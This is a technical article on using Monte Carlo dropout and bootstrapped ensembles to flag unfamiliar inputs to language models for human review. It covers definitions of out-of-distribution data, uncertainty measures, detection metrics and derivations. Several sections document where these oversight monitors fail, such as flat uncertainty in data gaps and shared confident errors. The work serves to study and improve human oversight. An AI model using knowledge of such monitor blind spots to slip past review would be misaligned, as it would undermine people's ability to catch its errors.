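# Monte Carlo dropout and bootstrapped ensembles as triggers for human review of unfamiliar inputs to frontier language models

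## What is an unfamiliar input, and how is a detector of one judged?

Monte Carlo dropout and bootstrapped ensembles both estimate how uncertain a neural network is by comparing several predictions for the same input. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network several times, each time with a random selection of its units switched off. A bootstrapped ensemble consists of several networks, each trained on its own random resample of the training data. People usually take agreement among the predictions to mean that the training data settled the answer, and disagreement to mean that the network lacks knowledge about the input. An operator can therefore use the amount of disagreement to decide when to send an input to a person.

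Frontier language models, the most capable language models of their day, are a hard case for such an alarm. Given any stretch of text, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next, and it writes by drawing one token after another. In pretraining, its developer trains it to predict the next token across an enormous body of text and code. The developer then fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a far smaller set of examples, such as instructions paired with good responses. After release, the model is used in many deployment contexts, which are settings defined by the model's task, users, instructions, available tools and the consequences of its output. The developer has tested some of these contexts, and customers create the rest. Whether disagreement can alert an operator to a context for which nobody prepared the model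 is a long-standing open question in the field.

### The proposal that uncertainty should call in a person

In AI safety, the idea goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which includes robustness to distributional change among its problems. A developer trains a model on one distribution of data, p₀, and deploys it on another, p\*, with plenty of labelled examples from p₀ and few or none from p\*. The paper's goal is a model that often performs well on p\* and "knows when it is performing badly", so that it can take conservative actions or ask for human input. Its examples include a cleaning robot that carries harsh factory chemicals into an office, and a classifier that makes a wrong medical diagnosis with such high confidence that nobody flags the case for inspection.

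Earlier work had used bootstrapping to estimate how much a network's learned parameters vary with the particular sample of data. Amodei and colleagues suggested testing whether it could also estimate performance outside the sample, since neural networks differ in several ways from the setting for which statisticians designed the bootstrap. They also noted that it may be unclear what to ask a person about a complicated output, and that in an emergency there may be no time to ask. They added that when agents explore by trial and error, people cannot check every action, so the system has to judge well which ones are risky.

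The proposal is still current. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) cites the 2016 paper for the view that recognizing gaps in knowledge can help decide when to seek human oversight.

### Unfamiliar relative to what?

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) only relative to a stated reference distribution. In *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) use a weak condition, that the joint distribution of inputs and labels differs between training and deployment. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found that earlier work had not formally defined the term, and they give a much stricter definition in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for image classifiers. They call a distribution OOD if, for any fraction below 1, some region contains more than that fraction of its probability and almost none of the reference distribution's.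 A photograph of a car is OOD in this sense relative to a dataset of labelled animals. Text distributions are seldom this separate. Two sources of English overlap heavily, and a single sentence could have come from either, so the weak definition is the workable one for language models, and an OOD input is one drawn from a different distribution than the reference.

For a language model there are three plausible references: its pretraining text, its fine-tuning data, and the uses its developer tested.

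Pretraining text is the hardest reference point to work with, though it looks like the natural choice. *LMD3* (2024), a study of how a model's behavior depends on its training data, applied it most literally, counting a query as in-distribution if it was copied from the training corpus of about 3.5 billion text sequences and as OOD otherwise. By that rule, the 14,042 test questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, are all OOD, however closely some passage in the corpus resembles them. A looser rule requires someone to know what the corpus lacks. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the shortage of OOD research on language models mainly to that difficulty, and *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that we often do not know exactly which data went into pretraining. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) created one clear case of OOD input by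 adding typing errors to the test stories for a model trained from scratch on stories generated by GPT-4, which should contain no such errors.

Fine-tuning data are smaller, and the developer at least has them. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (2023) describes the standard procedure in research on text, which is to fine-tune a pretrained model on the familiar data and then build the detector from the result. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) uses the original pretrained model as a stand-in for everything outside the fine-tuning set, on the argument that pretraining approximates the distribution of all human language. Treating the fine-tuning set as the familiar data works for a model with one narrow job, such as sorting a bank's customer queries, but poorly for a general assistant. Developers fine-tune an assistant on a modest set of examples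 so that it will handle requests unlike them, and a detector based on that set would flag requests constantly.

The third reference, the tested uses, is closest to the operator's worry. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) raised the question of how to define a shift for a model whose pretraining data may have included the test data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory of deep learning, partly answers it. Broad pretraining makes many subjects less unfamiliar, but the task rule, prompt style, tool interface or safety policy can still change. A model can look robust because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data, yet fail when the goals or hidden assumptions shift.

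Suppose a developer tests a model as a reference tool for pharmacists, who ask about doses, read the answer and decide for themselves. A hospital later connects the same model to its ordering system, where the reply becomes the order. A request to adjust an antibiotic dose for a patient with failing kidneys is familiar relative to pretraining text, which includes a lot of medical writing on the subject. But it is unfamiliar relative to the tested uses, because nobody checked how the model behaves when it can act without a pharmacist reviewing its reply. Most of what changed is not in the request itself, so a detector that receives only the text of the prompt has at most a few lines of tool instructions from which to detect the change. Conversely, a part number that a manufacturer invented last week is absent from the pretraining text but may be routine for a support assistant that the developer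 tested on such numbers.

Tested uses have one practical advantage: the developer can draw samples from them. But their boundaries are unclear, so someone must decide, without a formula, whether testing on pharmacists' questions covers nurses' questions.

### Near and far

How hard an unfamiliar input is to detect depends on how it differs from the reference. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the first version of the image benchmark, divides its test sets into near-OOD inputs, which differ from the reference only in meaning, and far-OOD inputs, which also differ plainly in style or source. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories such as airplanes, birds and trucks, near-OOD images are photographs of other objects, and far-OOD images include handwritten digits and surface textures. For the pharmacists' tool, a question about dosing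 a horse, phrased like all the others, would be near-OOD, and a chess game written in notation would be far-OOD.

The division between near and far inputs becomes harder to draw as the reference data become broader. ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 categories, is so varied that Zhang and colleagues found it hard or ambiguous to sort other images into near and far by meaning. They sorted them by how well existing detectors performed, so "near" in their work means difficult to detect. A language model's pretraining text is far more varied than ImageNet. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) also gives a theoretical reason for pessimism about near-OOD inputs. It shows that detection may not be learnable where familiar and unfamiliar data overlap, and it leaves a full theory of the near case as an open question.

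Distorted inputs are hard to classify in this scheme. Zhang and colleagues count a blurred photograph of a dog as in-distribution because it still shows a dog. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, treat both blurring and images from entirely new categories as shifts, and want a network's uncertainty to rise in both cases. An operator who cares more about errors than about whether an input belongs to a known category has reason to agree with them.

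### Two kinds of uncertainty, and a number for one of them

An input can be familiar and its answer still uncertain. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare predicting whether a coin will land heads or tails with guessing whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person may give each answer a 50% chance in both cases. The uncertainty about the coin is aleatoric, meaning that it lies in the outcome itself and remains however much anyone learns. The uncertainty about the word is epistemic because it comes from a lack of knowledge, and looking the word up in a dictionary removes it.

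Both kinds occur in language models. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example of each. Aleatoric uncertainty arises when several replies to a prompt are equally valid, and epistemic uncertainty arises when a model trained mainly on English has to work in a language with little training text. New training data can reduce epistemic uncertainty, and so can examples placed in the prompt, as *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) notes. For next-token prediction, the split between the two kinds is exact on average. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues write a model's expected loss as the entropy of the true next-token distribution, which no model can get below, plus the divergence between that distribution and the model's own. Better knowledge could remove the divergence. Nobody has the true distribution, so a detector needs a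 substitute computed from predictions alone.

Disagreement is the usual substitute. The entropy of a prediction, in bits, is H(p) = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the possible answers. With two answers it is 1 bit at 50/50 and 0 when one answer is certain. For M ensemble members or dropout passes with predictions p₁ to p_M and average prediction p̄, the mutual information is

I = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ H(p_m),

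the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the members. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, used this form to choose which examples a person should label next. It is large where the average is undecided while individual settings of the parameters are confident, and they read it as a measure of disagreement. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) gives the equivalent reading: it is the reduction in uncertainty about the answer that would come from learning the right parameters.

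With two possible answers, A and B, the formula gives:

| Probabilities of A/B from the members | Entropy of the average (bits) | Average entropy of members (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50/50 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Half 90/10, half 10/90 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Half 100/0, half 0/100 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All 99/1 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

The averaged prediction is 50/50 in the top three rows, so entropy alone cannot separate them, but mutual information can because it measures how much the members disagree. For a coin flip, every member should predict 50/50. If members confidently predict different outcomes, that suggests the training data did not determine the answer.

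The zero scores in two of the rows may be misleading. Members with no training on Swahili might all assign "kichwa" a 50/50 probability, which would give the same score as a coin toss. Members that all put 99% on a wrong answer also score zero. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues make the general point that disagreement between members cannot reveal errors they share. Uncertainty therefore may not match unfamiliarity, even when it is computed without approximation.

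Researchers also do not agree that "epistemic" uncertainty should mean disagreement between models. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, show that competing definitions give opposite results in the 100/0 against 0/100 case. Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if it is measured by disagreement, but near its minimum if it is measured by how many models remain plausible, since only two are left. If it is measured by how much training data lay close to the input, the case as described does not include enough information to determine it. Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty are also harder to separate in practice than in the table. In experiments that Kirchhof and colleagues report, the two estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across a wide range of methods, and the aleatoric estimates detected OOD inputs about as well as the epistemic ones did. An operator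 should not assume that high mutual information reflects only ignorance and not noise.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, concludes that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on where the new data come from. In Young's example, all training data come from place 0, where labels are fair coin flips, while a hidden bit fixes the label at place 1. A million more examples from place 0 carry no information about that bit, so the mutual information between the bit and the label at place 1 stays at one bit until a single observation at place 1 reduces it to zero. This fits the hospital example above fairly well, since further tests on pharmacists' questions might never settle how the model handles live orders, while a few supervised trials in the ordering system could.

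### Scoring the detector

A detector assigns each input a score, and the operator picks a threshold. If the score passes the threshold, the input is flagged, meaning it is sent to a person. The true positive rate, or detection rate, is the share of OOD inputs that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of familiar inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold never reduces either rate.

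Most papers report the AUROC, which does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the area under the curve of true positive rate against false positive rate across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The most common companion figure is the false positive rate at 95% detection, which is the share of familiar inputs flagged when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of OOD inputs. Papers differ in which class they count as positive, which changes this figure but not the AUROC. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as the positives, as in the definition above. Yang and colleagues treat familiar inputs as the positives, so their figure of the same name is the share of OOD inputs the detector wrongly accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar ones.

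A detector with a high AUROC can still be useless at the threshold an operator needs. A detector that scores 90% of OOD inputs above every familiar input, and the other 10% below every familiar input, has an AUROC of 0.9. To catch 95% of OOD inputs, the operator must set the threshold below the scores of all the familiar inputs, which makes the false positive rate 100%. Disagreement could plausibly fail this way if all the ensemble members give the same confident answer on some unfamiliar inputs.

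Real detectors show a milder version of this problem. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) tested ODIN, a method that scores an image by the network's highest class probability after some adjustment, on a network trained on CIFAR-10. The paper used a single threshold at which 5% of familiar images raised a false alarm. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of object photographs, the AUROC was 0.991 and ODIN missed 4.3% of the OOD images. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, the AUROC was still fairly high at 0.899, but ODIN missed 50.9%. A lower threshold cut the misses on SVHN to 17% but raised false alarms on nearly 20% of familiar images. ODIN did worse on SVHN even though the OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark classes it as far-OOD for this network, which is supposed to be easier to detect, and Tiny ImageNet as near-OOD.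 A second detector the paper tested had the opposite pattern, missing 14.1% of Tiny ImageNet and about 5% of SVHN.

The AUROC also does not account for how rare OOD inputs are. *A Survey on Assessing the Generalization Envelope of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) warns that the AUROC can mislead when the two classes have different base rates. The number of false alarms a reviewer reads for each true alarm depends largely on how rare OOD inputs are.

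Humblot-Renaux and colleagues object that benchmarks often adjust the threshold separately for each OOD test set, whereas a deployed system needs a single threshold chosen before the unfamiliar inputs arrive. They recommend setting it on familiar data, or on a separate set of OOD examples not used in the final evaluation. For a language model judged against its tested uses, the developer can fairly easily set the threshold on familiar data by scoring a sample of tested prompts and choosing the threshold that flags, say, 1% of them. The detection rate at that threshold is harder to measure, because it depends on deployment contexts that nobody has yet listed.

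## Why would switching off random neurons measure what a network does not know?

Each unit, or neuron, in a neural network computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a simple non-linear function. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues proposed dropout, which switches off random units during training. Its purpose was to limit overfitting, in which a network fits accidents of its training examples and then does badly on new ones, and it had nothing to do with measuring uncertainty. For each training example, the program independently keeps each unit with probability p and otherwise sets its output to zero. Because the active units vary between examples, no unit can depend on a particular other unit being present. After training, the usual practice is to keep every unit and multiply the weights by p, so that signals stay at their average training size.

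Monte Carlo dropout keeps switching off random neurons after training, so the network's predictions for the same input vary. Gal and Ghahramani (2016) argued in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* that this variation can be read as uncertainty, because each random selection of neurons is a sample from an approximate distribution over the networks that the training data leave plausible.

### From a posterior to the ordinary dropout loss

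The argument starts from Bayesian statistics, which treats the weights as unknown quantities. Write W for all the weights and D for the training data. A prior distribution P(W) describes which weights are plausible before any data arrive. The posterior P(W | D), which is proportional to P(D | W) P(W), describes which remain plausible afterwards. To predict the output y for a new input x, a Bayesian averages over the posterior:

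P(y | x, D) = ∫ P(y | x, W) P(W | D) dW.

An operator wants to measure how much predictions vary across the plausible weights. Measuring this exactly would require an integral over every possible setting of every weight, which nobody can compute for a network of useful size. Gal and Ghahramani state the problem for a deep Gaussian process, a statistical model that puts a probability distribution directly on functions. In a longer appendix (2015), they note that the same reasoning applies to a neural network with a distribution over its weights.

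Their next step is to replace the posterior with a simpler distribution, q(W), from which a computer can easily draw samples. For layer i they set

W_i = M_i · diag(z_i),

where M_i is an ordinary matrix of adjustable numbers and z_i is a list of random zeros and ones, each equal to one with probability p. Multiplying by diag(z_i) sets whole columns of the matrix to zero. Each column holds the connections leading out of one unit in the layer below, so zeroing it has the same effect as dropping that unit. Training can adjust the entries of M_i, while p fixes how often columns vanish.

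The adjustable numbers should bring q as close as possible to the posterior. The standard measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and grows as they separate. Minimizing the divergence from q to the posterior is equivalent to minimizing

−E_q[log P(D | W)] + KL(q(W) ‖ P(W)),

an objective that no longer contains the posterior. The first term is large if networks drawn from q predict the training data badly. The second is large if q strays far from the prior.

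The first term is a sum over the N training examples, and each part is an average over all possible selections of dropped units. Gal and Ghahramani estimate each average from a single random selection, which gives the right value on average. Dropout training does the same thing when it draws one selection for an example and computes the loss.

The second term turns into weight decay, the common penalty on the squared size of the weights. With a Gaussian prior, the divergence is approximately a constant plus p l²/2 times the sum of the squared entries of the M_i. Here l is a length-scale, which encodes a prior belief about how quickly the function varies. After division by Nτ, where τ is the precision of the outputs (one over the variance of their noise), and leaving out a similar term for the biases, the objective becomes

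(1/N) Σ loss(y_n, ŷ_n) + λ Σ ‖M_i‖², with λ = p l² / (2Nτ).

People who trained networks with dropout and weight decay were already minimizing this quantity. If the argument holds, they had unintentionally fitted an approximate posterior and could have used it to estimate the network's uncertainty.

The derivation has one weak step. The KL divergence between the distribution q and a Gaussian prior has no finite value, because q puts all its probability on separate points and the prior gives any single point a probability of zero. The 2015 appendix replaces each point with a very narrow Gaussian, notes that the divergence tends to infinity as the width shrinks to zero, and stops at the smallest width a computer can represent. In *Variational Bayesian dropout* (2018), Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani, the last of whom co-wrote the original argument, identified this as a defect and proposed a substitute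 objective, the quasi-KL divergence, that earlier workarounds approach in the limit. This gives dropout training a well-defined target but does not guarantee that q resembles the posterior.

### T random passes

The practical recipe is short. Run the input through the network T times with fresh random draws, and call the outputs ŷ₁ to ŷ_T. For a numerical output, the prediction and its variance are

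mean = (1/T) Σ ŷ_t

variance = 1/τ + (1/T) Σ ŷ_t² − mean².

The 1/τ term is the noise assumed in the outcome itself, and the rest is the variation among passes. For a classifier, the passes supply the separate predictions needed to compute mutual information. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes to draw smooth plots but got a reasonable estimate from 10. The passes can run in parallel, and the network doesn't need retraining if its developer trained it with dropout, but large language models usually aren't trained that way.

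The 2016 paper already proposes human review when a classifier's result is highly uncertain: "we might decide to pass the input to a human". Its examples are a post office that sorts letters by zip code and a system in a nuclear power plant. In one experiment, Gal and Ghahramani trained a small image network on handwritten digits, with dropout only before its last layer, and showed it a "1" in twelve stages of rotation. It classified the first five images as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7. For the images it called 5, the probability of that answer varied across almost the whole range from 0 to 1 over 100 random passes. An operator who saw only one confident output could have accepted the 5, but the variation gave a reason to ask a person.

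In another experiment, Gal and Ghahramani trained networks on the earlier part of a series of about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa in Hawaii, then had them extrapolate. Far from the training data, the network with dropout switched off gave a senseless prediction and no sign that it was unreliable. Monte Carlo dropout's average prediction was also wrong, but the predictions from its individual passes varied widely. This spread kept growing away from the data with ReLU units, which output zero for negative sums and the sum itself for positive ones, but levelled off with tanh units, whose output is bounded.

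In the paper's broadest comparison, dropout gave better predictive likelihoods than two other approximate Bayesian methods across ten regression datasets. The test examples came from random splits of the same data, so the comparison did not test unfamiliar inputs. According to the 2015 appendix, the uncertainty is also not calibrated, because its scale can change with the size of the data values. A standard deviation of 5 is unusually high if most inputs give between 0.2 and 2, but not if most give between 10 and 15. The suggested remedy is to rank each new score against the scores of the training data. An operator who sets a threshold using scores from tested prompts would be doing something similar.

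### One linear unit

A single unit without the non-linear function is simple enough to work out by hand, and it shows where the variation comes from. Let the output be f = Σ w_i x_i z_i, where the x_i are inputs, the w_i are weights, and each z_i is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The draws are independent, so their variances add:

Var(f) = p(1 − p) Σ w_i² x_i².

With weights (2, 1), input (1, 1) and p = 0.9, this is 0.09 × (4 + 1) = 0.45. Listing the four possible outcomes confirms it:

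| Inputs kept | Output | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 3 | 0.81 |
| First only | 2 | 0.09 |
| Second only | 1 | 0.09 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.01 |

The mean is 2.7 and the variance is 0.45. *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (Wager, Wang and Liang, 2013) derives the same sum of squared products for a common version of dropout that divides the surviving inputs by p. That version keeps the mean at 3 and would raise the variance here to about 0.56.

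The variance formula contains the weights, the input and the keep probability, but no count of the training examples near the input. Training data can affect the variance only through the weights, which are the same for every input, familiar or not.

Exact Bayesian inference gives different variances even for this one unit. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) gives the standard formula. If the prior variance of each weight and the variance of the noise are both 1, the posterior covariance of the weights is (XᵀX + I)⁻¹, where the rows of X are the training inputs. If the training set has 100 examples, all at input (1, 1), the exact variance of the prediction is about 0.01 at (1, 1). At (1, −1) it is 2, the same as before training, because the data fix the sum of the two weights but give no information about their difference. Dropout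 assigns (1, 1) and (1, −1) the same variance, whatever the weights are, because squaring removes the sign. Under both methods, the variance at (10, 10) is 100 times the variance at (1, 1), so dropout matches exact inference on the effect of an input's size but not on the effect of its direction.

A deep network is more flexible because its later layers receive inputs that the earlier layers have transformed. Training could in principle arrange the weights so that the products are small on familiar inputs and large elsewhere. But the ordinary loss does not directly reward this, so experiments are needed to find out whether it happens.

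### Does the variation shrink as data accumulate?

Epistemic uncertainty should fall as evidence comes in, but Osband and colleagues prove that with a fixed dropout rate it need not. They show in Lemma 1 that, for any network, loss function and regularizer (a penalty such as weight decay), duplicating the whole training set leaves the dropout distribution unchanged. Training minimizes an average loss plus a penalty, and the average does not change when every example appears twice, so the same weights remain optimal. Since the dropout rate is also the same, so is the variation. In the linear example above, going from 100 examples to 200 would halve the exact variance at (1, 1), from about 0.010 to 0.005.

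Osband and colleagues call the lemma "somewhat contrived", and exact copies of old data are not new evidence. A more telling example in their appendix uses a linear network with d units to estimate the average of some quantity. The standard deviation across dropout passes is the mean prediction times √((1 − p)/(dp)). With 100 units and p = 0.9, that is about 3.3% of the prediction, whether the network learned from ten measurements or ten million.

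Verdoja and Kyrki (2021), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, checked a similar formula by training linear networks on two sets of 3,200 values, both centered on 10, with standard deviations of 1 and 10. At a dropout rate of 0.2, the theory predicts an output variance of 0.050 for both sets, and the trained networks gave 0.058 and 0.076. Raising the rate to 0.5 increased the variance to 0.214 and 0.249, a far larger change than the much noisier data caused. They also found that a detail of the architecture could determine whether a network appeared certain, using a small non-linear network trained on noisy values scattered around a constant. When its last layer had a bias, a number added to the output regardless of the input, training set the weights to zero and put the answer in the bias, so the variation disappeared. The variation returned when the bias was removed.

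The main reply is that Lemma 1 holds fixed two settings that ought to depend on the data. One is weight decay. In Gal and Ghahramani's formula, the weight decay λ has the dataset size N in its denominator. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) point out in a footnote to *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* that a fixed prior therefore requires weaker weight decay on a larger dataset. This alone does not fix the method, because in the linear case weaker weight decay lets the weights grow, which slightly increases the dropout variance, whereas more data should reduce it.

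The dropout rate is the more important setting. Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) acknowledged the problem in *Concrete Dropout* before Osband and colleagues published their lemma. With a fixed rate, a network can lower its epistemic uncertainty only by shrinking its weights, which would also stop it from fitting the data. They call this a "degeneracy" and solve it by learning the rate during training. Part of the KL term depends only on the rate and pushes it toward 0.5. That part is divided by the number of training examples, so its influence fades as data accumulate, and fitting the data then pushes the rate down. The yes-or-no draw that decides whether to drop a neuron has no usable derivative, so they replace it with a smooth approximation that takes values between 0 and 1.

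They tested this on points scattered around a straight line, using datasets of 10 to 10,000 points and a network with three hidden layers. As the datasets grew, the learned dropout rates fell from near 0.5 in every layer to between 0.2 and 0.4, and epistemic uncertainty also fell. This technically satisfies Lemma 1, since doubling the dataset now changes the rate. Osband and colleagues respond that there is no guarantee of how fast the method approaches the exact posterior or how close it gets.

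Concrete Dropout learns one rate per layer and applies it to every input, so the rate reflects how much training data there is overall but not how much there is near a particular input. This is a further difficulty for detecting unfamiliar inputs. The straight-line experiment would not show this limitation, because it measured uncertainty on test points from the same distribution as the training data.

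### A posterior made of isolated points

Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, object to the shape of dropout's approximate posterior. A network with P weights that can each drop out independently has 2^P possible versions, and dropout puts all its probability on those. For the linear unit above, they are (2, 1), (2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), so true weights of (1.9, 1.1) would get a probability of zero. They show the same thing in a regression with ten weights, where they can write down the exact posterior. Dropout produces 1,024 candidate functions, none of which is the true one, while every Gaussian approximation they tried gives the true weights a positive density.

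Le Folgoc and colleagues also object that the approximation has many separate peaks by construction, even where the real posterior has only one. Once training has fixed the full set of weights, setting some of them to zero gives the positions of all the other peaks, so the data do not separately determine where those peaks fall. They suggest that dropout is better understood as a different model, with a prior belief that many weights are zero, and that it draws its zeros from that prior without updating it on the data.

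The zero-probability objection is the less damaging of the two in practice. An ensemble of five networks also puts all its probability on five points, and probably none of them has exactly the true weights. Foong and colleagues argue that, for nearly all tasks, a distribution over weights matters only through the predictions it produces, so a poor match in weights could still give a useful spread of predictions. The objection about the peaks is harder to dismiss because it concerns what produces the spread. If the alternatives come from deleting parts of one solution, their disagreement measures how much the prediction relies on the deleted parts. This reliance may well be greater on unfamiliar inputs, as with the rotated digit, but the Bayesian derivation does not prove that it must be.

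### A gap in the data

The most direct check is to leave a gap in the training data and see whether the uncertainty rises there. This matters for deployment because an unfamiliar use can lie between familiar ones. A developer might have tested a model on medical questions and on tool calls, but never on the two together.

Foong and colleagues prove that Monte Carlo dropout cannot pass this check in a network with a single hidden layer of ReLU units, if dropout is not applied to the inputs. They extend the formula for the linear unit to show that the variance of the output is a constant plus a weighted sum of the squared outputs of the hidden units. Each hidden unit outputs zero on one side of a boundary and rises in a straight line on the other, so its square is flat and then curves upward. A sum of such curves is convex, so along any line between two inputs it never exceeds the larger of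 the two end values. A network that is confident at two clusters of training data must therefore be confident everywhere on the line between them, whatever the prior, regularizer or training algorithm.

The restriction disappears with two hidden layers. Foong and colleagues prove that such networks can match any continuous mean and variance as closely as desired, but ordinary training did not find the right settings. They placed two clusters of training points in a plane and compared several methods with exact inference in an infinitely wide network, which is a Gaussian process. Between the clusters, the standard deviation from dropout was often about ten times too small, and adding layers did not help. They also started some networks from settings that already showed more uncertainty in the gap. Further training on the variational objective removed this extra uncertainty, so the objective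 seems to be part of the cause.

Their test on real data resembles a review queue. They started a network with five labelled examples from a naval propulsion dataset, then 50 times added the label of whichever remaining example had the highest predicted variance. The table shows the final test error, on a scale where always predicting the average gives about 1.

| Hidden layers | Dropout, highest variance | Dropout, random choice | Gaussian process, highest variance | Gaussian process, random choice |
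|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

Choosing by variance cut the Gaussian process's error by a factor of three or more. With dropout, it did much worse than random choice in networks with one hidden layer and made little difference in deeper ones. Foong and colleagues picked this dataset because they had already seen such methods fail on it, so the result doesn't show how common such failures are. They also say that gaps matter most for data with few dimensions, since in high dimensions few points lie between others.

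In December 2025, Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik repeated the check in a simple setting in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*. They generated noisy points from a wavy curve, removed everything between −0.5 and 0.5, and trained on 15, 50 or 150 of the remaining points. The dropout network had two hidden layers of 32 units and a dropout rate of 0.15. They compared it with a Gaussian process and with a Bayesian neural network whose weights they sampled from the posterior. Both comparison methods gave narrow error bands near the data and wider ones inside the gap and beyond the ends of the range. The dropout band had nearly the same width everywhere, at every training set size. A version with two input dimensions and a hole in the middle gave the same result, with dropout's variance constant across the hole although its errors there were large.

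The study used toy problems, small networks and a single dropout rate, and did not try learned rates. The sampled Bayesian network also used tanh units while the dropout network used ReLU, so the two differed in more than method. Djupskås and colleagues want more experiments before anyone rejects the method altogether. The flat band beyond the ends of the range also contrasts with the carbon dioxide experiment, where the spread of a much larger ReLU network grew away from the data.

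When Djupskås and colleagues changed the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights, the average prediction changed but the band stayed flat. They then pooled the predictions of networks trained on 50 points from several seeds. The pooled band widened in the gap and beyond the ends, much as the Bayesian ones had, because the networks differed most where data were scarce. Pooling networks without dropout gave a band even closer to the Bayesian ones.

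## Why would disagreement among bootstrapped networks reveal gaps in their training?

Bootstrapped networks differ in their training data as well as in the random seeds that Djupskås and colleagues varied. Resampling shows how much a prediction depends on which data the developer happened to collect. Where there are no training data, resampling adds little disagreement, and most of it has to come from the networks' random starting weights or from something that plays the same role.

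### Resampling the data

Bradley Efron proposed the bootstrap in 1979 to estimate how much a statistical result would vary if someone collected the data again. Collecting new data is usually impractical, so the method uses the existing sample as a stand-in for the population. A computer draws N examples at random from a dataset of N, putting each one back before the next draw, so some examples appear several times and others not at all. It repeats this many times and calculates the result on each resample. The spread of these results is the estimate.

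The version for neural networks has three steps:

1. Draw K resamples of the training set, each as large as the original.
2. Train one network on each resample, starting from its own random weights.
3. Run a new input through all K networks and measure how much their predictions differ, for example by the variance or the mutual information.

*Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) describes a design that needs less computation. K output branches, called heads, sit on top of one shared network, and each head learns from its own resample of the data. With ten heads, the system took less than 20% longer to run than a single ordinary network, but sharing the lower layers makes the heads less varied.

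Suppose we fit a line through the origin, y = wx, to two training examples, both at x = 1, with targets 1 and 3. The slope that best fits a resample of these examples is the average of its two targets.

| Resample | Probability | Slope | Prediction at x = 1 | Prediction at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example twice | 1/4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| One of each | 1/2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Second example twice | 1/4 | 3 | 3 | 9 |

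The variance of the prediction is 0.5 at x = 1 and 4.5 at x = 3. It is proportional to x² because each prediction is the slope times x. It also depends on the amount of data. Duplicating both examples would halve the variance at x = 1 to 0.25, whereas under Lemma 1 the dropout variation would not change.

The disagreement grows away from the data, as an operator would want, but the growth comes entirely from the assumed form of the model. Neither example provides any information about x = 3. A model that predicts the same constant for every input would give 1, 2 or 3 on these resamples, so its variance would be 0.5 everywhere. The line has zero variance at x = 0, where there are also no data, because it is forced to pass through the origin. A neural network's layers and activation functions also impose assumptions about extrapolation, but their effects are much harder to work out.

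*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* proves that, as the number of examples n grows, the ratio between the exact Bayesian mutual information and its bootstrap estimate tends to 1, while both shrink in proportion to 1/n. The proof assumes that some setting of the parameters reproduces the true distribution, and that enough data would identify that setting. A gap in the training data can violate the second assumption, as the previous section's examples at (1, 1) do by leaving the difference between the two weights undetermined. The theorem therefore applies to questions that more data of the same kind would settle, which may not include questions about an unfamiliar deployment context.

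### Disagreement where there are no data

Osband and colleagues gave a recipe in 2018 by which an ensemble reproduces the exact posterior for a linear model with Gaussian noise. Let σ² be the variance of the noise and λ the prior variance of each weight. For each member, add fresh noise of variance σ² to every training target, which gives new targets ỹ_i, and draw a set of weights θ̃ from the prior. Then find the weights θ that minimize

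Σ (ỹ_i − θᵀx_i)² + (σ²/λ) ‖θ̃ − θ‖².

The first term fits the noisy copy of the data. The second resembles weight decay but pulls each member toward its own random draw instead of zero. Their Lemma 3 states that the resulting θ is an exact sample from the posterior.

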